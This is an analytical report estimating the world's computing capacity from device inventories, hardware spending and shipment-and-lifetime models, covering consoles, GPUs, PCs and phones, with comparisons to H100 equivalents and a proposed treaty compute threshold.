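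On this measure, people used 6 to 9% of the installed general-purpose capacity over the two decades, so the capacity was more than ten times what they used. Actual use must have been lower still. For internet connections, counting real traffic instead of reported hours cut the estimate by a further factor of 13 (author's calculation), though nobody knows whether the factor for computers is similar. Naik cites a lower estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that people used 0.1 to 1% of the capacity of home computers.

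The table shows how each class's share of the 2007 general-purpose total changes.

| | Share of installed capacity | Share of effective capacity | Implied use (hours per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% | 1.7 |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Mobile phones and organizers | 6% | 13% | 4.7 |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% | 8 |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% | about 24 |
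| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% | close to 0 |

The last column is this report's calculation. Hilbert and López estimate that servers were in use a third of the time. Servers made up 3% of installed capacity and 11% of effective capacity, which implies that overall use was about 9%. The hours for the other devices are calculated from that figure. They are approximate because the published shares are rounded, and for supercomputers the rounded shares would give slightly more than 24 hours.

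Some later uses of these data, including Naik's notes, give supercomputers 0.03% of installed capacity and calculators 0.3%. But the original chart lists the figures in the same order as its legend, which gives supercomputers the 0.3%. The effective shares confirm this. Overall use was about 9%, so a class with 0.03% of installed capacity could supply only about a third of a percent of effective capacity even if it ran day and night, well short of the supercomputers' 4%.

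The gap between installed and effective capacity was even wider in 1986. Calculators were the largest class by installed capacity, but almost all of them were sitting unused, and servers and mainframes supplied 89% of effective general-purpose capacity.

Gross effective capacity also favors devices that people leave on but use lightly. Hilbert and López point out that it overstates the capacity of mobile phones relative to supercomputers, which are used heavily for most of the hours they run. The 13% for phones is therefore probably too high and the 4% for supercomputers too low.

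A government that seized machines could stop their owners' work and use the full installed capacity. If it borrowed them only when they were idle, it could use just the spare capacity, which in 2007 was still about 90% of the general-purpose total. Both are upper limits, because neither allows for the difficulty of making so many separate machines work on one job.

Confusing capacity with actual use can cause large errors. Naik in one place describes the 6.4 × 10^18 as the number of computations per second that the world's general-purpose computers actually performed, though elsewhere he correctly treats it as capacity. A reader who accepted the first description and scaled the figure up to estimate capacity would overstate it by a factor of 11 to 17 (author's calculation).

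### How well the figures hold up

The growth rates are the most reliable result because a constant error cancels out of them. If Hilbert and López had rated every machine at three times its real speed in every year, growth would come out the same. Even an error that grew or shrank tenfold between 1986 and 2007 would change the 61% annual growth rate only to between 44% and 80% (author's calculation). The same error could make the total for a single year ten times too high or too low.

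The shares within the general-purpose group are also fairly dependable, since most of those machines were rated on the same scale. PCs and consoles together held 91% of the group's installed capacity in 2007, and no plausible error in the server figure would overturn their lead. Most general-purpose computing power was therefore outside data centers that year. This may well have changed, because the big cloud companies have since bought enormous numbers of servers.

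Nobody can convert the figures to FLOP/s with any confidence, because the ratio of FLOP to instructions isn't fixed. When Naik tried to update the total to 2014, he arrived at "roughly" the zettaFLOPS range (10^21 FLOP/s) but noted that he still needed a rule for converting MIPS to FLOPS.

The inventory is even less informative about AI training, which depends on 16-bit matrix arithmetic, memory bandwidth and fast links between chips. An instruction count does not measure any of these. The series also ends ten years before NVIDIA introduced its first tensor cores.

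The method has lasted best. Hilbert and López published about 300 pages of assumptions and sources so that others could correct and extend their work, and a researcher could in principle redo the computing part with current device counts and a FLOP/s rating for each class of device. Nobody appears to have done so. Hilbert's page lists a 2014 update for storage and telecommunications and a 2017 update for telecommunications, but none for computation. Estimates of general-purpose capacity for later years have often just extended the 2007 figure at an assumed growth rate.

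## Working back from money spent on hardware

Counting devices takes a great deal of work, and money offers a shortcut. Anyone who knows what the world spends on hardware, and how much performance a dollar buys, can calculate the computing power it has bought:

capacity = yearly spending × FLOP/s per dollar × fraction still working, added up over all years of purchase

If buyers spent $40 billion on graphics chips in 2022, each dollar bought 40 billion FLOP/s, and all those chips still work, that year's purchases add 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s to the stock. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the cost of any proposed total. It was used that way first, in 2016, to object to a guess by Vipul Naik.

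### Naik's guess and the world-output check

Naik guessed in 2014 that the world's computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity, though he added that this would take a prohibitive amount of energy. If both groups of computers in the 2007 inventory had kept growing at their historical rates for seven years, the total would have reached about 1.5 × 10^22 instructions per second, which is close to the lower end of his range. To reach the upper end, the total would have had to more than triple every year (author's calculations).

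In February 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejected Naik's whole range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. Its *Global computing capacity* puts the cheapest hardware at $3 per GFLOP/s (10^9 FLOP/s) and its lifetime at about three years, so each GFLOP/s costs about $1 a year. At that price, maintaining a stock of 10^22 FLOP/s (10^13 GFLOP/s) would cost $10 trillion a year, and maintaining 10^24 would cost $1,000 trillion. World output was then about $80 trillion a year, so Naik's range implied that the world spent between 13% and 1,300% of its output on computing hardware.

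Grace (2016), on the group's blog, made the same comparison with wealth. She tripled Naik's figures to allow for two years of growth and found that the hardware would be worth 40% to 4,000% of the world's wealth. The 2007 inventory is plausible by this kind of test. Grace valued its total at $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's world output, using a price of about half a cent per million instructions per second.

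The weak point in the objection is the price of $3. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) derived it from benchmark results for six combinations of a CPU and a GPU, which cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOP/s, counting the price of both chips. The group's November 2017 estimate, in *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), was much lower, at $0.03 per GFLOP/s of a graphics chip's rated peak, or up to $0.30 if real performance is a tenth of the peak. The group did not believe that prices had fallen 10- to 100-fold in two years. It attributed the discrepancy to error and noise, but never found the source of most of it.

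The objection looks different with the later prices. The table shows the yearly cost of each stock as a share of world output, again assuming a three-year life. The author calculated the last two rows.

| Price per GFLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 13% | 1,300% |
| $0.30 | 1.3% | 130% |
| $0.03 | 0.13% | 13% |

The upper end of Naik's range is implausible at every price. But the world could have afforded the lower end at either of the later prices, so cost alone doesn't rule it out. Adding other expenses barely changes this. AI Impacts put three years of electricity at about 13% of the purchase price, and found that a complete server cost 36% more than the processors inside it.

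### A total for the end of 2015

AI Impacts also used the formula to make its own estimate, in five steps:

1. The world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on computing hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per GFLOP/s, that money bought 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. Hardware lasts about three years, so the stock is three times one year's purchases, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21.
4. The simplifications probably overstate the total, though by less than a factor of four, so the lower end drops to 7.5 × 10^19.
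5. The 2007 inventory had already found about 2 × 10^20, and the stock is unlikely to have shrunk, so the lower end rises to that figure.

The result is 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015.

The fivefold spread in step 1 comes from conflicting market statistics. One figure from the data company Statista puts hardware spending at $418 billion for 2012, while another puts it at $987 billion for 2013. AI Impacts could not explain the difference and used a range wide enough to cover both.

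Step 4 is to weigh errors that would push the total in opposite directions. Hardware may last longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen a little since early 2015, both of which would raise the total. But many buyers don't choose the cheapest hardware, and purchases in earlier years were probably smaller than in 2015, both of which would lower it. The faster purchases grow, the less the earlier years add. If purchased capacity grew by 86% a year, the historical rate for application-specific chips, three years of purchases would total only 1.8 times the latest year's, instead of the three times that constant purchases would give (author's calculation).

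The floor in step 5 is measured in instructions per second, which AI Impacts treats as similar to FLOP/s. Graphics chips made up about 94% of the 2007 total, so most of the floor comes from FLOP/s ratings that the inventory converted into instructions per second. Treating the floor as FLOP/s is safe only if that conversion was close to one for one.

AI Impacts notes that its range corresponds to a believable 0.3% to 1.9% of world output, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because the calculation started from spending. The range also implies that the stock had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, after growing by 61% to 86% a year for two decades. Grace called this slowdown a puzzle and did not resolve it.

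The slowdown may just reflect the high price. At $0.30 per GFLOP/s, step 3 gives 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, with growth of about 40% to 70% a year since 2007 (author's calculation). Those totals are certainly too high, because they assume that every dollar spent on phones, laptops and servers bought the cheapest graphics chips. But even at $1, the upper end of the growth range would be nearly 50% a year (author's calculation). AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date, warns that it may have been inaccurate even for 2015, and refers readers to a later estimate.

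### The 2023 total for GPUs and TPUs

AI Impacts published that later estimate in April 2023. It covers only graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and it applies the formula year by year with low, middle and high assumptions for each input.

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on GPUs | exponential growth before 2017, none from 2022 to 2023 | slow linear growth before 2017, fast linear growth after | none from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth to 2023 |
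| FLOP/s per dollar | trend for machine-learning GPUs | trend for all GPUs | trend for the best-value GPUs |
| Average life | 3 years | 6 years | every GPU since 2010 still exists |
| GPUs (FLOP/s, 32-bit) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| TPUs (FLOP/s, BF16) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Total | 1.41 × 10^21 | 3.98 × 10^21 | 7.77 × 10^21 |

The price trends come from a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu for Epoch AI, which used 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. The 32-bit performance that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years across all models, every 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. AI Impacts calls the hardware lifetimes it uses highly speculative. Its six-year average is based on anecdotal claims. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov,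 Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), the source for the three-year average, covers a single supercomputer.

The only public figure for TPUs was Google's statement that its Oklahoma data center had 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The low case counts only that site. The high case assumes the same capacity at all seven Google sites that seemed to have TPUs. The best guess assumes the same number of chips at each site, but with older, slower versions at some. TPUs are such a small part of the total that these assumptions have little effect on it.

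The spending figures matter far more, and they are harder to check because consulting firms keep the methods behind them in paywalled reports. A press text on TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, put the GPU market at $19.75 billion for 2019. WePC's *Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market Statistics, trends and data* gives $25.41 billion for 2020, and Global Market Insights' *Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market* gives more than $40 billion for 2022. The three figures fit steady growth of about 25% a year, but the reports they come from may not count the same things.

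According to a catalog entry, the last of these reports, *Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market Size*, covers dedicated and integrated GPUs in computers, phones, tablets, consoles and televisions. It also covers design and simulation software, training, consulting and maintenance, none of which adds any FLOP/s. AI Impacts inferred from a sample that the report even counts the graphics units in Apple's devices, which Apple doesn't sell separately. The group says the estimate could be far too low if the report in fact counts only stand-alone GPUs.

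The 2023 total therefore includes gaming cards, integrated graphics, phone chips and AI accelerators, but not CPUs. Because it includes frontier accelerators, it doesn't measure the other hardware alone, though frontier accelerators were still scarce then. Epoch AI's spending data for the first quarter of 2023 imply sales of about 60,000 H100s, which would supply about 0.1% of the total at ordinary 32-bit rates (author's calculation). The larger problem is that the total doesn't show how much computing power is in gaming cards that could train a model and how much is in the graphics units of televisions.

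Using one price trend for all these products also distorts the total. At the $30,000 that Epoch AI assumes for 2023, an H100 costs about $0.45 per GFLOP/s at ordinary 32-bit rates. The cheapest card in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) cost $0.03 per GFLOP/s. A formula that prices both alike gives perhaps fifteen times the 32-bit speed that spending on data-center chips actually bought. In dense 16-bit arithmetic the H100 also costs about $0.03 per GFLOP/s, so the distortion largely disappears at the precision that matters for training (author's calculations).

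The number of H100s equivalent to the total depends heavily on numerical precision. The total equals 59 million H100s at ordinary 32-bit rates, but only 4 million at 16 bits if the other hardware runs no faster at 16 bits than at 32 (author's calculation). The total is based on peak rates, as AI Impacts later noted, and at 40% of peak the best guess would fall to 1.6 × 10^21.

The 2023 estimate is stronger evidence than the price check against the lower end of Naik's range, which is 10^22 FLOP/s for 2014. Its high case counts every GPU sold since 2010 and still reaches only 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The GPUs that existed in 2014 made up a small part of that, so 10^22 is almost certainly too high for 2014 unless the market reports missed most sales.

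### How much each input matters

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in spending or price causes a proportional error in the total. Errors in hardware lifetime have less effect when purchases are growing fast, because most of the stock is then new.

A simplified version of the 2023 calculation assumes that spending grew by 25% a year and that the performance a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, so each year's purchases added about 1.66 times as much capacity as the previous year's. If hardware lasts six years on average, purchases from 2020 to 2022 make up 84% of the stock in early 2023. The table shows how the total changes when one assumption changes (author's calculations).

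| Changed assumption | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Chips last 3 years on average | −27% |
| Every chip since 2010 still works | +8% |
| A quarter of the spending went on software and services | −25% |
| Since 2014, prices fell only tenfold per 17 years | −62% |

The last row uses AI Impacts' 2020 trend for the cheapest cards at the prices shops charged. Epoch AI's trend for all GPUs is about twice as fast, with a tenfold improvement every eight years. The two studies cover different cards and different kinds of price, and neither weights its data by how many of each model people bought. An average of list prices over 470 models can therefore differ considerably from what buyers got for the average dollar.

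The low end of the published range is 65% below the best guess and the high end is 95% above it, and lifetime explains only a small part of either gap. AI Impacts set all three inputs low to get the low total and all three high to get the high one. If the uncertainties in the inputs are independent, the range is wider than they alone would justify, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the market report counts the wrong things. Lifetime mattered much more in the 2016 calculation because it assumed equal purchases every year, so a six-year life would have doubled the total.

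The spending data have become less reliable since 2023. Global Market Insights' *Graphics Processing Unit Market Size & Share 2024 to 2032* (2024) puts the 2023 GPU market at $52.1 billion. Epoch AI counts about $39 billion of spending on AI chips that year, in 2025 dollars. That would leave roughly $15 billion for all gaming cards, consoles, phones and integrated graphics. By comparison, the GPU market was more than $40 billion in 2022, when spending on AI chips was much lower.

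By 2025 the figures cannot be reconciled. Two market reports sold through the reseller GII put the entire GPU market that year at $83 billion and $72 billion. In Epoch AI's data, spending on Nvidia's H20, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 chips alone came to about $155 billion (author's sum). Repeating the 2023 calculation with current market reports would miss at least half the money. Subtracting AI-chip spending from either market total to isolate ordinary hardware would give a negative number.

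### What money can rule out

This method is much better at ruling out totals than at estimating them, because a ceiling requires only a generous spending figure and a low price per unit of computing power. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works on. At 16 bits, that is about 88 GFLOP/s. The table shows what three possible totals would cost at that rate (author's calculations).

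| Total at 16 bits, peak | Purchase cost | Cost per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP/s | $1.1 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 10^24 FLOP/s | $11 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 10^25 FLOP/s | $114 trillion | $38 trillion |

A stock of 10^25 FLOP/s would have cost nearly half of 2015 world output each year for three years, which rules it out. A stock of 10^24 is very hard to believe, because its yearly cost is two and a half times the highest figure AI Impacts used for all hardware spending in 2015. The world could have paid for 10^23. The unexplained estimate that all artificial computation in mid-2025 equalled 30 million H100s is easily consistent with hardware spending. At dense 16-bit rates, that much computing power would cost about $340 billion, slightly less than the $355 billion that Epoch AI's figures show for AI chips alone from 2023 to 2025 (author's sums).

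## Shipments and lifetimes: PCs, graphics cards, consoles and phones

Spending figures give an upper bound on the world's computing power but don't show which devices hold it. Shipment counts, which manufacturers and market analysts publish each quarter, are a more direct source for consumer hardware. Converting them into computing power also requires knowing how long the devices last and how fast each model runs.

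### The stock model

The calculation follows each year's devices to the present:

capacity today = units shipped × share that survives × FLOP/s per unit, added up over all years of sale

The middle term comes from a survival curve, S(*a*), the share of devices that still work *a* years after their sale. In the simplest curve, the same fraction of the remaining devices fails every year. If that fraction is 4%, S(*a*) is 0.96^*a*, so 82% of devices still work after five years and 66% after ten.

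Many products instead have few losses at first and heavy losses later. Engineers often describe this pattern with a Weibull curve, S(a) = exp(−(a/λ)^k), where S(a) is the share surviving to age a, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The loss rate is constant when k = 1 and rises with age when k is greater than 1. For products that last five years on average, 67% survive two years and 20% survive eight if k = 1, compared with 96% and 5% if k = 3 (author's calculations).

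The area under the survival curve is the average life. If shipments are steady, the stock equals yearly shipments times average life, whatever the curve's shape. This shortcut helps when only recent shipments are public.

### Failure, retirement and the drawer

A device can go out of use because it breaks, because its owner scraps it while it still works, or because it ends up in a drawer. A repair log records only breakage. A survey of active users leaves out both scrapped and stored devices, although a government could still collect and use the stored ones. Anyone giving a lifetime figure therefore has to state which of these events it counts.

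The best public data on breakage come from Titan, a US supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. Ostrouchov and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of data from its 18,688 GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study that reuses their data, counts the first failure, if any, of each of 19,319 GPUs. The host computer lost contact with 1,127 of them, and 3,093 had a memory error that error correction could detect but not repair. The other 78% had no recorded failure of either kind.

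That is roughly 4% a year (author's calculation). It probably overstates permanent losses, because a GPU can fail more than once, so failed GPUs must often have gone back into service. AI Impacts' low case, a three-year average life, also came from Titan, but at a constant failure rate it would mean that 86% of the GPUs failed within six years (author's calculation). Titan's operators had to rework the GPUs three times, once because of the circuit boards, so an early faulty batch may explain part of the difference.

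Heat made failures more likely. *SSH-Net* reports that GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet survived less often than those in the bottom cage, and Ostrouchov and colleagues also found that reliability depended on how well heat escaped. A gaming card runs for fewer hours than a supercomputer's GPU, but often in a dustier and worse-cooled case, so 4% is only a rough guide for gaming cards in homes. It is a poor guide for phones, because people drop them and their batteries wear out.

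Titan also shows that GPUs can be retired while they still work. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that the laboratory decommissioned the whole machine in the summer of 2019. Most of its GPUs had never failed by then.

### A worked example: the PlayStation 5

Game consoles suit the stock model because one maker sells nearly identical machines for years. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation Hardware* gives PlayStation 5 (PS5) sales by quarter up to June 2026. Sony's fiscal year starts in April. Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 97.9 million, Marvel’s Wolverine tops 2.4 million* (2026) adds 2.6 million for July to September. The table applies a loss of 4% a year to these sales (author's calculation).

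| Fiscal year of sale | Units sold (millions) | Average age (years) | Survival | Still working (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 79% | 6.2 |
| 2021 | 11.5 | 5 | 82% | 9.4 |
| 2022 | 19.1 | 4 | 85% | 16.2 |
| 2023 | 20.8 | 3 | 88% | 18.4 |
| 2024 | 18.5 | 2 | 92% | 17.0 |
| 2025 | 16.0 | 1 | 96% | 15.4 |
| 2026, to September | 4.2 | 0.25 | 99% | 4.2 |
| Total | 97.9 | | | about 87 |

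The PS5's graphics unit has 2,304 arithmetic circuits that run at up to 2.23 gigahertz. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 32 bits, or twice that at 16 bits, for a 16-bit peak of about 20.6 TFLOP/s. The 87 million working consoles have a combined peak of 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s (author's calculation). This total is slightly too low because it treats the faster PS5 Pro as an ordinary PS5, but Sony reports sales to retailers, so it also includes some unsold consoles, which makes it slightly too high.

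The choice of survival curve has a modest effect on the total, which would be 2.0 × 10^21 if no PS5 had ever failed and 1.5 × 10^21 if 10% failed each year (author's calculations). Most PS5s are less than five years old, so even at a high failure rate, relatively few would have failed so far.

Lifetimes matter more for the PlayStation 4, of which Sony sold more than 117 million, nearly all of them before 2021. If 4% fail each year, about 80 million would still work. Sony counted 125 million monthly active PlayStation accounts in June 2026. If each working PS5 had one active account, about 40 million accounts would be left for the PS4, which suggests that about 40 million working PS4s are unused (author's calculation). This figure is only illustrative, because families share consoles and some players own two.

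The unused PS4s would add very little computing power. An original PS4 reaches 1.8 TFLOP/s, so even 80 million of them have less than a tenth of the PS5 total.

Microsoft doesn't publish unit sales for its Xbox consoles, and Nintendo's machines are much slower than the PS5. The author assumes a central value of 0.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all other consoles, including the PS4, which brings the total to 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

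### Graphics cards: shipments and installed base

Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards for PCs in the second quarter of 2026, according to the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Shipments were lower in 2024, at 9.5 million in the second quarter, according to the firm's figures reported by TechPowerUp, and 8.1 million in the third, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024).

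The published quarters since the start of 2024 average about 10.4 million cards, or 42 million a year (author's calculation). TechPowerUp also reported the firm's count of more than 2.1 billion cards sold between 2000 and mid-2023, but most of those are no longer in use.

Jon Peddie Research also forecasts the installed base, though its forecasts have moved a great deal:

| Date of forecast | Forecast for | Yearly growth rate in the forecast | Installed base (millions) |
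|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2028 | −6.0% | 119 |
| December 2025 | 2029 | −0.7% | 152 |
| 2026, second-quarter report | 2030 | −2.5% | 193 |

The middle row comes from *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025). The forecast rose by 62% in under two years, even though all three forecasts assume a shrinking market. If shipments fall by 2.5% a year, the latest figure implies that a card stays in the base for about 4.7 years (author's calculation). The same release puts the future penetration of cards in desktop PCs at 130%, which would mean more cards than desktops. Either the base includes cards outside ordinary desktops, or the forecasts for cards and PCs are inconsistent.

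Short-term changes in shipments are also a poor guide to the stock. I-Connect007 reported that Peddie expected the market to fall by almost 10% in 2026 because many customers were putting off replacing their PCs. But shipments in the second quarter were 6.6% higher than a year earlier. Peddie's theory is that buyers rushed to get cards before prices rose further. If so, some buyers bought earlier than they otherwise would have, and later quarters will be weaker.

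At sales of 42 million graphics cards a year, an average life of four, five or eight years gives a stock of about 170, 210 or 340 million (author's calculation). This assumes that sales before 2024 were similar.

### The mix of models

Shipment totals don't distinguish $300 graphics cards from $2,000 ones. The best public source for the mix is the monthly hardware survey by Steam, Valve's PC game store. For January 2026, Steam (2026) lists 66 desktop graphics card models by name, which account for 64% of the surveyed machines.

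Weighting each model's speed by its share gives an average of about 40 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or one twenty-fifth of an H100's speed (author's calculation from manufacturers' specifications). The calculation uses dense 16-bit rates with a 32-bit running sum, except for old cards that are no faster at 16 bits, where it uses 32-bit rates. The RTX 4060, the most common card that month, reaches 30 TFLOP/s.

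The computing power is concentrated in the newest and most expensive cards. About one in eight of the listed cards used a design from 2017 or earlier, but those cards had only about 1.4% of the total speed. The RTX 50 series, then about a year old, made up 15% of the cards and 26% of the speed (author's calculations). Estimates of total computing power therefore depend less on how long old cards last than on which cards people have bought recently.

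Steam's sample has several biases:

- It covers people who play PC games, and their cards are probably faster than those in office desktops and other PCs. Applying the Steam average to all cards therefore overstates the total.
- The sample changes from month to month. When the RTX 5070 overtook the five-year-old RTX 3060 in November 2026, Schroth (2026), in *November Steam Survey*, ruled out a change in the number of Simplified Chinese users as the cause.
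- Valve has misreported some hardware. In early 2026 it fixed an error in the memory size of some cards and changed how the survey handles PCs with several graphics units, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026).

Large swings have continued since that fix. ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reports that the share of PCs with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory fell by 9.3 percentage points in November, while the share with 8 gigabytes rose by 8.1. A change in the sample or the reporting is a far more likely cause than ITHome's explanation, the spread of new mainstream cards, because gamers can't have replaced that much hardware in a month. The shares of individual models moved much less, so the average speed is more reliable than the memory figures.

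Jon Peddie Research's card count leaves out gaming laptops. In the January survey, there were about 18 machines with a labeled laptop graphics chip for every 100 with a listed desktop card, and the laptop chips averaged about 28 TFLOP/s. Adding laptops in that proportion raises the central total from 8.4 × 10^21 to 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s (author's calculations). The true number of gaming laptops may be a good deal higher, because some older laptop chips have the same name as the desktop version.

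Small cloud companies and research groups install some gaming cards in servers because the cards cost much less than data-center chips. Epoch AI's count of AI chips doesn't include these cards, so including them here doesn't count them twice. A government could use them more easily than the same number of cards spread across people's homes.

### Ordinary PCs and MIRI's ratio

Most PCs have no separate graphics chip and rely on a small graphics unit built into the processor. One such unit, Intel's UHD 620, was common in office laptops of the late 2010s and reaches about 0.8 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, while the later Iris Xe reaches about 4. The processor's own cores typically add less than 1 TFLOP/s, mostly at 32 bits.

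These speeds let us test MIRI's claim that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as fast as most consumer PC hardware. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic, as the treaty's definition does (author's calculations from specifications).

| Machine | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Number needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| PC with RTX 5090 | 210 | 5 |
| PC with RTX 4090 | 165 | 6 |
| PC with RTX 5080 | 113 | 9 |
| PC with RTX 5070 | 62 | 16 |
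| PC with the average Steam desktop card | 40 | 25 |
| PC with RTX 4060 | 30 | 33 |
| PlayStation 5 | 21 | 48 |
| Laptop with Iris Xe | 4 | about 250 |
| Laptop with UHD 620 | 0.8 | about 1,200 |

MIRI's range fits the top gaming cards. Cards in or very close to that range were in about 4% of the machines in the January survey. AMD's RX 9070 XT, which was in 1.57% of machines in November according to ITHome, would also qualify. The ratio is between 15 and 50 for most gaming PCs and in the hundreds or more for ordinary laptops.

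MIRI doesn't state a precision, but the range fits better at 32 bits on ordinary circuits, where an H100 is about four times as fast as an RTX 4060 and five times as fast as an RTX 3060. At the treaty's 16 bits, the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents equals about 75 PCs with an RTX 5090, 400 average gaming PCs, or 4,000 laptops with Iris Xe graphics (author's calculation).

MIRI's ratio therefore makes the proposal look more intrusive than it is. An ordinary office would need thousands of laptops to pass the limit. The businesses most likely to pass it are those with many powerful graphics cards, such as animation studios.

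The total for ordinary PCs requires more guesswork. Peddie reports that 14 million desktop processors shipped in the second quarter of 2026, a third fewer than a year earlier, and laptops outsell desktops. If 250 million PCs of all kinds ship each year and last five years on average, about 1.25 billion are in use. Subtracting the roughly 250 million with separate graphics chips leaves a billion. At an average of 2 TFLOP/s each, they would have 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about as much as the consoles (author's estimate). Neither the annual shipment figure nor the average speed comes from a measured series, so the result could easily be off by a factor of three.

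### Phones

Smartphones outnumber all the other devices combined, and analysts mostly agree on how many ship. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 255.3 million for the third quarter of 2026. The analyst firm Omdia counts 254.7 million, down 20% from a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. Investment analysts at Loop Capital put the figure at 251 million in a note that Freedom Bunker reposted as *More Pain To Come* (2026).

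The trackers differ much more on individual brands. Loop Capital puts Xiaomi's shipments at 25 million phones, while IDC puts them at 30.7 million, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). These differences mostly cancel out in the world total, but they matter when estimating how many phones of a given speed exist.

Loop Capital puts phone shipments at 1.237 billion for 2025 and forecasts 1.08 billion for 2026. Shipments are falling because people are keeping their phones longer and memory chips have become very expensive, partly due to demand from AI data centers. The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026) quotes a Counterpoint Research analyst saying that consumers are also turning to refurbished phones. In the stock model, a buyer who keeps an old phone lowers shipments and lengthens the average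 life, so the number of phones in use barely changes but their average speed rises more slowly.

About 4.8 billion smartphones are in use, given shipments of 1.2 billion a year and an average life of four years. A cheap phone's graphics unit runs at perhaps 0.5 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and a flagship's runs several times faster. If the average is 1 TFLOP/s, the total is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s (author's estimate). The average speed is the least certain input because many phone makers don't publish their phones' speeds.

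An older, informal forum estimate covered phones and small embedded devices together. It multiplied the 27 billion chips with ARM processors (the design used in phones and many appliances) sold in 2020 by five years of sales and 10 billion FLOP/s per chip. The total was 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP/s, slightly more than the same post's figure for graphics cards. A commenter objected that most low-power chips perform about 1 billion FLOP/s, and that until a few years earlier most had no floating-point circuits and probably couldn't reach a tenth of that.

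The objection is sound for embedded chips, and at 1 billion FLOP/s each the total drops to 1.35 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But the original estimate is far too low for phones. Phones make up only about one in twenty of the ARM chips, yet at 1 TFLOP/s each, five years of phone sales would supply about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than four times the original estimate for all 135 billion chips (author's calculation). The comparison with graphics cards is also flawed because it assumes sales of 12 million cards a year, which is closer to what the industry ships in a good quarter.

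### DeLong's estimate and the AI units in phones

The economist Brad DeLong guessed in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (May 2026) that the world's computing capacity was perhaps 10^10 TOPS. One TOPS is a trillion operations per second, here on 8-bit numbers. He assigned about 4 × 10^8 TOPS of this to high-performance computing, heavily used cloud servers and well-run company data centers.

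DeLong's figures for all the world's computers and for data centers are both too low. Epoch AI's 15 million H100-equivalents come to 3 × 10^10 TOPS at 8 bits, three times his world total and about 75 times his data center figure (author's calculation). The note is also inconsistent about where the capacity is, saying first that the overwhelming share is not in people's houses and later that most of it is in their pockets and on their desks. DeLong presents the exercise as a thought experiment, and it shouldn't be used as a total.

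At 8 bits, though, DeLong may be right about phones. Recent phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a small matrix unit used to recognize speech and improve photographs. NPUs in flagship phones are rated at 35 TOPS or more, while many cheap phones have slow ones or none. If all 4.8 billion phones averaged 10 TOPS, they would total 4.8 × 10^10 TOPS, equivalent to 24 million H100s at 8 bits (author's estimate). That would exceed Epoch AI's baseline for all AI chips.

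Little of this capacity could train a model. NPUs are built for inference, or running a finished model, where 8-bit integers are enough because rounding each parameter to one of 256 values loses little quality. Rounding each result that way during training would erase most of the tiny adjustments. Developers do train with 8-bit floating-point numbers on data-center chips, but they keep more precise copies of the parameters. Some NPUs also handle 16-bit numbers, at a lower speed.

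Memory is an even tighter limit. Running an 8-bit model takes one byte of memory per parameter. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip also stores the adjustments, running averages of past adjustments, and a 32-bit copy of each parameter. A model with one billion parameters fits easily on a phone for inference but needs about 16 gigabytes to train, more than most phones have (author's calculation). Developers can split a model across devices, but the devices must then communicate constantly.

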